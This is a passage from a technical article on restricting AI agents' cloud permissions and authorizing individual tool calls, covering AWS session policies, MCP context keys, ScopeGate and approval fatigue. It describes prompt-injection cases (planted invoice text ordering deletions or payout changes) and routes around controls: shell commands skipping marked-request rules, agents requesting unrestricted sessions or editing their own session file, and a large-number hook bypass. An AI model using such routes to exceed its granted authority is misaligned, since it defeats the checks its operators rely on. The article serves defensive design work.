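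The tests didn't use a real model, and the researchers haven't yet added the broker to any of the toolkits. They also wrote each subtask's limits as an exact list of actions and resources. Someone would have to turn Ana's sentence about invoices into such a list, and if the list included approving an invoice, a hijacked agent could still approve it.

### Administrators, absent users and shared memory

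A security team might object that tying an agent to its user achieves little when the user is an administrator with access to nearly everything. That is true of an agent that uses the administrator's credentials. With the overlap, the agent's own role still sets a limit:

P(agent) ∩ P(administrator) ⊆ P(agent).

If the administrator has every permission, the overlap is the agent's entire role. The company therefore can't rely on users' permissions to narrow a broad role, because they wouldn't narrow it in the most dangerous sessions. At Ana and Ben's company, an administrator's session could both request and approve spending. Microsoft's directory, Entra, limits the agent's side of the overlap by blocking agents from receiving many highly privileged roles and permissions. Microsoft also doesn't let administrators consent to those permissions for an agent.

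Scheduled agents are harder to handle because they run without a user whose permissions could limit them. When an administrator turns off builders' credentials in Copilot Studio, agents that run on a schedule or in response to events fail, because every tool call needs a live sign-in. Token exchange partly solves this, since the authorization server can issue a refresh token that lets a program obtain new access after the user has gone. But the agent then keeps some of the user's authority, and somebody has to remember to withdraw it when the user changes jobs.

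AWS's *Supported authentication patterns* recommends an agent's own identity for scheduled work and token exchange for signed-in users. AWS expects many agents to need both. It seems safer to give the two kinds of work separate roles. A nightly job that looks for billing errors may need only b, whereas the chat agent's role has to cover whatever its users ask for. If users could also instruct the nightly job, they would be acting through its role, and Ben could use it to read billing. Mogull also distinguishes agents that work for a user from agents that work alone, and says the latter need their own credentials and an attributable log. In a survey he cites, only 18% of organisations were highly confident that their access systems could handle autonomous agents.

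Shared memory can expose restricted data even when every request to the cloud stays within the permissions that the user and the agent have in common. Suppose Ana asks about an unpaid bill, and the agent saves the customer's name and balance. That afternoon Ben asks why the same customer's service keeps restarting, and the agent mentions the debt. The agent took the balance from its memory instead of requesting it from the billing system, so nothing checked whether Ben may read billing data.

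One remedy is to keep each user's memory separate. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity on Amazon ECS*, a repost of an AWS article, describes an agent that files its sessions under each user's identifier. But if the agent's role can read every user's files, this separation depends on the agent's code choosing the right ones, as with the department filter for shared documents. A storage service that checks the user's identity would give stronger protection.

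Separate memories also prevent the agent from using what it learned with one engineer to help the next, which may be the reason for having a memory. A company that wants to share entries could label each one with L, the set of permissions needed to read its sources, and show it to a user u only if

L ⊆ P(u).

The customer's balance would have the label {b}, so the agent could use it for Ana but not for Ben. The agent has to check the user's permissions when it retrieves the entry, because they may have changed since it saved the entry. To see a summary that combines several sources, a user needs the permissions for all of them. If the agent wrote a note linking the unpaid bill to a record that only people with r may read, the note's label would be {b, r}, and neither Ana nor Ben could see it.

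## Limiting a role before the agent acts

An agent working for an administrator may be limited only by its own role, so the company must decide how much that role allows. The company can set limits when it creates the role, or as late as just before a single tool call.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege limits permissions to those a job requires, which is hard to know in advance for an agent. AWS suggests asking instead how much damage the agent could do if it acted outside its intended use. An agent that cleans up temporary files might mistake production data for temporary data, or follow instructions planted by an outsider. It might also connect to a compromised MCP server that misuses the agent's credentials, which can happen even if the model makes no mistake.

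The two questions can have different answers. The clean-up agent needs permission to delete files to do its job, so least privilege allows it. AWS doesn't rule out that permission either, but wants the company to decide which files it covers and what safeguards apply.

Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the privileges they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.

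### How AWS combines policies

AWS refuses every request from a role unless a policy allows it. Four kinds of policy can affect the result:

- The role's own policy grants permissions.
- A permission boundary, which an administrator attaches to the role, sets the most that the role's policy can grant.
- A session policy limits one set of temporary credentials. The program that requests the credentials supplies it.
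- An organisation-wide policy limits all principals in the accounts it covers.

The last three grant nothing. Let I, B, S and O be the actions that the role policy, boundary, session policy and organisation-wide policy allow, and let D be everything that any of them explicitly denies. The effective permissions are

E = (I ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) \ D,

meaning whatever all four allow, minus the explicit denials. If there is no boundary or session policy, that term drops out. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user's boundary covers storage, monitoring and servers, and her policy allows only the creation of new users. The two have nothing in common, so she can do nothing.

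Resources such as storage buckets can have policies too, and these work differently. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, permission from either the role's policy or the resource's policy is normally enough when both are in the same account. A bucket's policy can therefore give an agent access that its role's policy doesn't mention. Whether the boundary and session policy still limit that access depends on how the bucket's policy identifies the agent, as AWS (2025) explains:

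| The bucket's policy allows | Limit from the boundary and session policy |
|---|---|
| The role, by name | Full |
| One session of the role, by name | Explicit denials only |
| Everyone, on condition that the caller has this role | Explicit denials only |

If R is what resource policies grant to the role by name, and T is what they grant in the other two ways, the formula becomes

E = (O ∩ (((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ T)) \ D.

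T is outside the part that B and S limit. A boundary that merely fails to mention payroll files won't keep an agent out of them if the payroll bucket's policy names the agent's session. A boundary that explicitly denies access to those files will. (Encryption keys are an exception in the other direction, because a key's own policy has to allow access.)

Boundaries can also limit developers who create roles for agents. In another AWS example, an administrator called María lets Zhang create users only if he attaches a boundary that she wrote and he can't edit. When he forgets to attach it, AWS refuses to create the user. Zhang has no access to storage himself, but he can create a user who has it, and AWS points out that María is effectively trusting him with storage. The boundary limits his authority as well as the new users' permissions. A company could apply the same condition to anyone who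 deploys agents with automatically created roles.

### Narrowing one tool call

Suppose a company has 40 storage buckets, and the policy on its agent's role allows reading and deleting files in all of them. The role's permissions boundary leaves out the payroll bucket, and an organisation-wide policy prohibits deleting backups, which are in another bucket. Someone asks the agent to check the total on an invoice.

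Before the tool runs, the software around the model requests temporary credentials for the role and supplies a session policy that allows only reading from the invoices bucket. The tool signs its request with those credentials. The effect of each policy is:

| Policies that apply | Buckets the tool can read | Buckets it can delete from |
|---|---|---|
| Role policy | 40 | 40 |
| Role policy and boundary | 39 | 39 |
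| The same, with the organisation-wide policy | 39 | 38 |
| The same, with AWS's ready-made read-only session policy | 39 | 0 |
| The same, with a session policy for the invoices bucket | 1 | 0 |

AWS's sample code for agents uses the ready-made read-only policy. This policy prevents deletion, but an agent checking one invoice could still read 38 unrelated buckets.

Now suppose the invoice contains planted instructions to delete old invoices, and the tool sends that request. The role policy, the boundary and the organisation-wide policy all permit the deletion, but the session policy doesn't, so AWS returns an access-denied error. The same happens if the model misunderstands the user and requests the deletion by mistake, because AWS doesn't evaluate the reason for a request. However, a planted instruction to read a different invoice in the same bucket would still succeed.

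Session policies are optional, so an agent may be able to avoid them. If the model can run commands with credentials that can assume the role, it can request a new session without a session policy and delete files from 38 buckets. The hotel agents got around a limit in a similar way by altering their own session file. The right to assume the role therefore has to belong to software that the model can't control, and the agent's execution role should have few permissions beyond basic ones such as writing logs.

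AWS's *AssumeRole* lists some limits on sessions. A session lasts at least 15 minutes, so the credentials remain valid long after a two-second tool call ends. If the software used one role to assume another, as an agent on AgentCore does, the session can last at most an hour. The text of the session policies can't exceed 2,048 characters, so a policy that names a few dozen buckets individually may not fit.

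Session policies also require control over the code of the agent or the MCP server. A company that uses a ready-made coding assistant can only choose the assistant's role and set boundaries and organisation-wide policies in advance. If the assistant uses a developer's role, a boundary on that role also restricts the developer.

### Marks on calls through Amazon's MCP servers

AWS addresses this with context keys, which are facts about a request that a policy can test. It adds two keys to every request that passes through an MCP server it manages. One records that the request came through such a server, and the other records which server. AWS adds the keys itself, so a caller can't forge them. A policy can then let a developer delete files directly but deny deletion when the request comes through a managed server.

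The marks apply to a wide range of actions, since one of these servers can call more than 15,000 AWS operations. AWS announced that it would stop requiring a separate permission to use the servers. Companies will then be unable to withhold that permission, so they will need rules based on the marks if they want to treat agents differently from developers on the same role.

An agent with shell access can avoid such a rule by running the equivalent command itself, which sends the request straight to AWS with the developer's credentials and no mark. The rule denies only marked requests, so the deletion goes through. AWS acknowledges this and says that narrow roles, boundaries and organisation-wide policies have to restrict direct requests. It also suggests removing command-line tools from agents that don't need them.

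A rule that allows an action only through an MCP server is harder to bypass than one that blocks the action there. One of AWS's examples allows operations on Kubernetes clusters (groups of servers that run containers) only if the request came through the MCP server for that service. A shell command lacks the mark that identifies such requests, so the rule doesn't allow it. This works only if no other policy allows the same action. The rule also stops people who use the role from running these operations directly, so it suits roles that only agents use.

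AWS published that example twice, both times with a denial attached to block other MCP servers. In one version, the denial applies only to marked requests. The other version omits that condition, so it would also block every direct request from a role that has other permissions on the clusters, because AWS treats a missing mark as "not equal" to the permitted server's name.

MCP servers that customers run themselves don't add these marks. Their developers can attach labels to a session instead, but the company then has to trust that nobody has altered the server's code.

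### Microsoft's and Google's advice

Under Microsoft's July 2026 guidance, each agent keeps one stable identity with a named owner and a minimal role. When a task needs more access, the agent receives an additional role for a limited time, then returns to its minimal role. Microsoft suggests building roles around small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, and using separate roles for reading and changing data.

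If a developer forgets the session policy in Amazon's design, the agent gets the full role and nobody notices. Forgetting to arrange the extra role in Microsoft's design is easier to notice, because the task stops and somebody complains. However, Microsoft's design becomes unsafe when the extra role has no expiry date, because temporary access then becomes permanent.

Microsoft describes how, in practice, a team gives an agent a broad Reader role for what looks like a read-only job. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than intended instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft also recommends checking the combined permissions of an agent's roles, since several reasonable roles can add up to dangerous access. Its own Azure SRE Agent starts with a much coarser choice between two permission levels, Reader and Privileged.

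Google's main option is a service account created by the customer, which it recommended after Unit 42's study of Vertex AI. Google has also introduced separate identities for agents on Agent Engine, so agents need not share an account. Both options let a company give each agent a different role, but neither alone narrows that role for a particular task.

### Deriving permissions from a plan

Limiting a role still requires working out which permissions the task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that calculates them for agents that use services such as Gmail and Dropbox. These services group their operations into OAuth scopes, and several scopes may permit the same operation. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations can be reached through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

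MiniScope starts with no permissions and handles each request in four steps:

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it intends to call.
2. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan.
3. The user approves any new scopes once, for the session or permanently, or refuses them.
4. A checker blocks every call outside the approved scopes. It holds the user's real credentials, so the agent never sees them.

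If x(v) is 1 when the solver chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, the solver minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v),

on condition that at least one chosen scope covers each operation in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits.

Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately can permit more operations than necessary. Suppose a plan has two operations, and the narrowest scope for the first permits three operations while the narrowest for the second permits four, for a total of seven. If a third scope covers both planned operations and permits only five, the solver chooses that one.

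Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications. They also asked language models to choose the scopes. The commercial models found the least permissive set in 70–83% of cases and the open models in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time.

They then compared the scopes that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the scopes their tools needed, and found six connectors that asked for too much:

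| Connector | Operations permitted | Operations permitted by the minimal scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT presented its Gmail connector as read-only, but the scopes allowed it to change and delete email. The connectors may have changed since 2025.

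Which set of permissions MiniScope treats as "least" depends on how it measures cost. Counting operations gives a deletion the same cost as a harmless listing, although a developer can substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. If two sets tie, the solver chooses between them arbitrarily, and one may be much more dangerous than the other.

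A larger problem is that the agent writes the plan. If planted text has added a deletion to the plan, the solver works out which scope the deletion needs. The user then has to notice that a request to answer an email has turned into a request for full access to the mailbox. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Someone who had already chosen "always allow" for the wider scope would not see a prompt.

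Scopes are also too coarse for the invoice example. MiniScope could separate reading from deleting, but it wouldn't limit the agent to one bucket. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking the arguments of each call to enforce that limit, but they left this out partly because asking users so many detailed questions might lead them to approve everything.

### Whether permissions can follow tasks

Kanchi argues that least privilege for individual tasks "is not achievable at scale", because no organisation reissues its access policies for every ticket. Kanchi didn't test this claim, and session policies partly address the problem. With them, a company writes the role once, and software narrows its permissions for each call without anyone editing the role.

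Knowing what each session policy should contain is harder. A company could generate the policies from an accurate record of assignments, such as the one Kanchi's monitor relied on. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a system that keeps a similar record. On one protected route, the system checks the task's scope and whether the agent still holds the assignment before sending a call.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, predicted permissions from the task description. The study used 600 made-up requests at a fictional company with 15 permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. Compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, setting limits for each department reduced the weighted exposure by 27.9%. Adding the model's prediction for each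 task raised the reduction to 84.4%.

The department limits are a fairer starting point, since few companies would give every agent every permission. The predictions removed 78.3% of the exposure those limits left, but 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed. These mistakes count as reduced exposure, so a program that granted nothing would score 100%. Before the experiment, Noyan set two requirements for deployment: fewer than 10% of tasks missing a needed permission, and a precision of at least 0.90. No configuration met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but it gave unnecessary permissions to 42% of all tasks, compared with 23% for the trained model.

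Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to permissions that are too broad. For example, one permission allowed reading any database, whatever it contained. Cloud policies can limit a permission to a particular storage bucket, but a program would then have to predict the right bucket as well as the right action.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) reports the best results. Its system derives the approved operations and their arguments from the user's request. In tests, it allowed every harmless task and blocked every malicious call. Surapani and colleagues caution that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may include requests the user did not intend. They want researchers to report wrongly refused requests, the burden on users and delays, as well as blocked attacks.

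*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system that fixes the limits of a coding agent's authority before the agent reads any text from files or tools, so text planted there can't widen them. The disadvantage is that the agent may need access nobody predicted halfway through a repair.

Refused requests can also weaken security. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns against adding permissions whenever an agent gets an access-denied error without checking whether the agent should have made the request. A role that is too narrow at first can become too broad this way after a few months. The guide places session policies at the third of five maturity levels and boundaries on every agent role at the fourth, so AWS evidently doesn't expect most companies to start with them.

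Narrowing permissions for every call also requires requesting new credentials from the token service each time, and AWS limits how many of these requests a customer can make per second. An agent that sends thousands of calls in a short time could hit this limit. It can reuse credentials for similar calls, but those credentials then cover more than one step.

The security team knows what must never happen, so it can write the boundary and the explicit denials. A tool's developer knows which actions the tool uses but not which invoice or server the next user will ask about. The developer can reasonably write a session policy that leaves the resource blank, with ordinary code filling it in from the ticket. If the model fills in the blank, planted text can influence which bucket it selects, much as such text could influence the choice of hotel in the booking experiment.

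Limiting the role in advance works for repairs and routine jobs, where a ticket usually specifies what to change. Kanchi's objection is stronger for investigations. When an engineer asks why checkout is slow, nobody knows at the start which logs will matter, and a policy written to match each of the model's choices limits very little. The agent then needs a role wide enough to search, but that role can be read-only and exclude the payroll and customer data that the company wouldn't want in an answer.

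## Checking each tool call

Even a carefully limited role allows many calls that nobody asked for. For example, an agent with permission to restart services can restart the wrong one. A company can catch some of these mistakes by checking each call and its arguments just before the call runs.

### Offering a tool and authorizing a call

An agent's developer chooses which tools to offer the model. If one issues refunds, the model can write a call to it with any amount and any account number. The runtime usually checks the call against the tool's schema, which describes the arguments and their types. This check can confirm that the account number is text, but not whether the account belongs to a customer or a thief.

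Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes choosing which tools a model can use from per-call authorization, which decides whether a specific call with its particular arguments is allowed. A runtime that only controls which tools are available effectively lets the model authorize its own calls, and planted text can influence what the model writes.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, which set out least privilege, also set out complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access when it happens instead of relying on a check made at the start. Designers usually divide this check between two components. A policy decision point receives a description of the proposed call and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy enforcement point sits in the call's path, requests that decision, and forwards or blocks the call. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy,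 Four Interception Points*, adds a setting for when no decision arrives, which either blocks the call (fail-closed) or lets it through (fail-open).

The policy has to come from a source the model can't edit. Suppose it lists one approved account for a shop's payouts. Text planted by an attacker may lead the model to request a payout to a different account, but the call fails because that account isn't on the list. If the model could edit the list, the attacker could make it add the account first and then send the payout.

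Mellafe Zuvic would exclude everything a model has produced, including policies drafted in advance. That seems stricter than necessary if a person reads the draft and no outsider's text went into it. *MetaPermit* (2026) takes a middle course. It has a model infer five facts about a call, then applies fixed rules to them. Two of the facts depend only on the user's request, so text the agent retrieves can't change them. An attacker has to make the model infer a whole set of false facts, which is harder than inducing a single "allow" but not impossible.

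### The June 2026 audit

Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three toolkits to see whether they check a tool call's argument values against a policy after the model writes the call and before the tool runs. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex help developers build agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let developers limit which tools the model can use, but none checks the argument values by default.

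LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually validates the types of the arguments, and runs it. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and can use a key with restricted access, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer or web address the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may check more. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's normal procedure changed a shop's payout account to an attacker's.

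The audit doesn't report its findings as vulnerabilities. The toolkits leave authorization to the developer, as Dantuluri and Sundi also found for LangGraph, and a developer who knows this can add a check. The demonstration used a fixed call in place of a real model's output, so it doesn't measure how often a model would write such a call.

Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models, in which planted text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time and the 15 flagship models 18.9%. These rates count only attempts, because the test environment blocked any real effect. The difference is reported without a confidence interval, and both groups included models with high rates. GPT-4o mini, already an old model, attempted the action every time.

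Mistral Large attempted the action far more often when the planted instruction seemed to serve the task (45.9% of trials) than when it was crude (2.7%). All the scenarios in that comparison came from one author's collection, so the exact rates may not carry over to other agents.

### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that decides on each call without using a model. It has five stages:

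1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted argument, such as an account number, must have an approved value.
3. **Money ceiling.** An amount must be a finite number between zero and the limit.
4. **Idempotency.** Some calls must come with a key that identifies the request, so that a system can recognise a repeat. The key comes from trusted software, not the model.
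5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every earlier stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks, which included disguised account names, altered tool names and strange amounts. The attacks had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which refused an amount only if it was above the ceiling. The special value "not a number" passed because it never counts as above the ceiling. The current version accepts an amount only if it is within the range.

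In another test, an attacking model had 40 tries and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate denied, along with 9 malformed calls and 2 harmless ones. In a separate test, ScopeGate refused none of 10 harmless calls.

The author tested his own tool on small test sets. Ten harmless calls are too few to show that ScopeGate rarely refuses legitimate work. The results against attacks are not very surprising, because an exact comparison with a short list will reject any account that isn't on it. Keeping the list correct is harder, because somebody has to know the legitimate accounts in advance, and a company with thousands of suppliers adds new ones every week.

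### Restarting a service

The same stages suit a cloud repair. Suppose a ticket assigns Ben to restart the checkout service, which runs on ten servers, and he passes the job to the agent. The agent's role can restart every service. The company puts an enforcement point in front of the restart tool, with a policy that

- accepts only the service named in the ticket,
- allows a restart of at most two servers at a time, in place of a money ceiling, and
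- requires a key that the ticketing system issues for each step.

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restart two checkout servers, with a key | Allow | Passes every stage |
| Restart two payment servers, with a key | Deny | The ticket names another service |
| Restart all ten checkout servers, with a key | Deny | Too many at once |
| Restart two checkout servers, without a key | Deny | The agent may be repeating itself |
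| Delete the checkout service | Deny | The policy doesn't list that tool |

Both Ben's permissions and the agent's role allow the restart in the second row. The check can refuse it only because the policy includes the assignment, and only if the agent can't edit the ticket. A restart of two checkout servers at the busiest hour of the day would still succeed, because the policy has no rule about time.

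Amazon sells a check of this kind for agents on AgentCore. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that the policy runs outside the agent's code. A gateway between the agent and its tools turns each call into an authorization request. AWS says the request contains the tool's name, the gateway, the call's arguments and the user's identity, which comes from a login token. An example rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user called John issue refunds under $500.

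Such a rule could limit Ben's agent to two servers, but it couldn't look up the ticket. AWS's *Schema constraints* says that a policy can normally use only the call's own input as context. The company would have to include the ticket's service in Ben's login token or check it somewhere else.

### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put an enforcement point, from a guard beside the model to the service that receives the request. A guard beside the model can take the user's question into account, but an agent with a command line may be able to bypass it. The receiving service is much harder to bypass, but it often gets only the role's credentials. Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers because no single place offers both context and control.

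A company then needs one policy to have the same effect wherever calls are checked. Shaw tested this on his own system, Oathpost, which can check calls inside the agent's code, at an MCP gateway, at a network proxy, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Each full test run made 1,865 comparisons. With one exception, the decisions matched wherever a checkpoint could handle the call.

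When an argument contained a whole number of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, the hook never contacted the decision point. Fail-closed sessions refused the call but kept no record of a decision. Fail-open sessions, which are Oathpost's default, let the call through, so an agent could bypass a correct policy by writing a very large number. This is a small programming error, but attackers look for calls that skip the check, and complete mediation requires every call to reach it.

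The checks also take time. Shaw measured median delays of 39.5 to 91.8 milliseconds on a laptop. An engineer waiting for a restart wouldn't notice a delay that short, but the delays might add up for an agent making thousands of calls.

### NVIDIA's three conditions

NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model*, a reference design, combines three checks. The destination must be on the network's list of permitted addresses, the service must accept the credentials, and the agent's configuration must permit that type of action on that service. The design would refuse a restart request from an agent configured only for diagnosis, even if the agent could reach the cloud and had valid credentials.

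A separate program, the credential proxy, holds the credentials and makes the call, so the agent never has them. The attack in AgentCorruption began with an agent handing over its credentials, which an agent in this design couldn't do. NVIDIA also limits the agent to a subset of the user's permissions, recorded for each engagement.

The action types are broad, though. Permission to restart doesn't specify which service or how many servers, so a company would still want to check each call's arguments.

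NVIDIA usually lets an agent read, search, summarise and draft without review, provided that its inputs are trusted and a person uses the output. It requires review if untrusted data is involved, the agent changes something, or its output goes to another agent without a person in between. An operations agent reads logs that outsiders can write to, so applied strictly, this rule would require a person to review almost every investigation.

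### When human approval helps

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

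Anthropic was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, and testers in an artificial environment may be less careful than engineers working on their own systems. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they click through familiar prompts and sometimes skip review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31.

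A better prompt helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers a series of requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
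| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they were probably more alert than usual because unsafe requests came up so often.

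Asking for approval more often can make oversight less effective. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. Beyond some point, sending more requests let more dangerous actions through, and an attacker could exploit this by hiding one bad request among many routine ones. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, which Anthropic's experiment makes plausible.

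Approval is most useful for a few serious decisions that the reviewer can understand. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. An engineer might review a plan to move the payment database to another server, while ordinary code checks requests to read logs. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

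The approval must also apply to the exact call that runs. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the complete call, so changing any argument cancels the approval. Without this check, a reviewer could approve a restart of two servers and the agent could restart ten.

### Calls that add up to a forbidden result

A check can be correct on every call and still permit something the company forbids. Ana and Ben's company requires different people to request and approve spending, but its shared agent can do both. Suppose the policy allows each type of call for amounts up to $1,000. Ben asks the agent to request $900 for a supplier and then to approve the request. Both calls pass all five of ScopeGate's stages, so Ben spends the money without anyone else's approval.

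The ceiling doesn't prevent repeated payments either. Ten payments of $900 would each pass, for a total of $9,000. The idempotency keys wouldn't help, because each is a separate payment with its own key.

The problem is that the decision depends only on the current call. If d(c) is the decision on call c, then

d(request) = allow and d(approve) = allow

means that the agent can make both calls in succession. To permit each one but forbid the pair, the decision has to take the form d(c, h), where h is a record of what has already happened. Checking Ben's own permissions would stop this particular conversation, but not an outsider whose planted text reaches both Ben's and Ana's sessions.

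In a September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such combinations as a major unresolved gap. They compared ten families of security mechanism with seven requirements. Two families, data-flow controls and tokens that record where an action came from, partly met this requirement, and the other eight didn't address it at all. They found no mechanism that compares everything an agent has gathered with the task the user set. An action may break the limit even when every access was authorized, so checking each call separately can't detect it.

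They focus mainly on information. An assistant that may read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts could infer a relationship that none of those sources reveals on its own. The spending example extends their point to actions, and is somewhat easier to handle because software can count dollars more easily than it can measure what somebody might infer.

**Cumulative budgets** deal with repetition. If the agent has already spent x₁, …, xₙ, the check allows a further payment x only if

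x₁ + … + xₙ + x ≤ B,

where B is the budget. With a budget of $2,000, the third payment of $900 fails. All agents and sessions have to share one counter, or two agents could each spend the full budget. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* similarly warns against treating limits on the number of calls as merely a way to control costs. But Ben's single payment of $900 is well within the budget, so this remedy leaves the missing second person unaddressed.

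**Rules against combinations** are closer to what the company needs. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a proposed call would complete a forbidden combination within a session. A rule could prevent the agent from requesting and approving spending in the same session. Ben could get around it by opening a second session, or by making the request under his own login and having the agent approve it, which leaves only one call in the agent's history. The check would need the payment system's record of each request and the identity of the person behind it.

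**Data-flow tracking** follows information from one step to the next. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file. The agent may send files, and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a check on the final call finds nothing wrong. Their monitor keeps a record L(z) of the sources behind each file z. For a new file z′ made from z₁, …, zₖ,

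L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The new file's record therefore includes the invoice rows, whatever the agent names the file. The monitor can compare that record with the user's instruction before the agent sends anything.

In tests with two small open models, each run 120 times under attack, the monitor reduced the number of runs with an unauthorized effect from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. When some of the monitor's records were missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. A company whose agents use many outside tools is likely to have such gaps. The method is promising for preventing leaks, but it would do little about Ben's two calls, because no restricted data passes between them.

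Amazon has since announced AWS Greenlight, a service that looks for dangerous sequences of tool calls in advance. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reported on 1 December that it was available in preview and presented it as an alternative to constant human approval. The analyst Frank Dickson, cited in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that a solver searches the possible orders of an agent's tool calls for one that breaks a rule. Rules can depend on earlier steps, and the service also looks for permissions that are dangerous only in combination.

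A search by software is valuable because fifty tools form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, too many for people to check by hand. Greenlight is also newer than the mechanisms Surapani and colleagues reviewed, and the spending case requires a rule that depends on earlier steps.

However, Dickson points out that its proofs assume the tools correctly report what they did, and don't establish whether the agent can reach its tools through another gateway. The proofs can show that the rules are consistent, but not that they are the right ones. A language model drafts the rules, partly from the agent's past behaviour, so a team could approve a rule that permits something the agent shouldn't have been doing. And if no rule requires two people for spending, Greenlight may let one agent do both people's parts.
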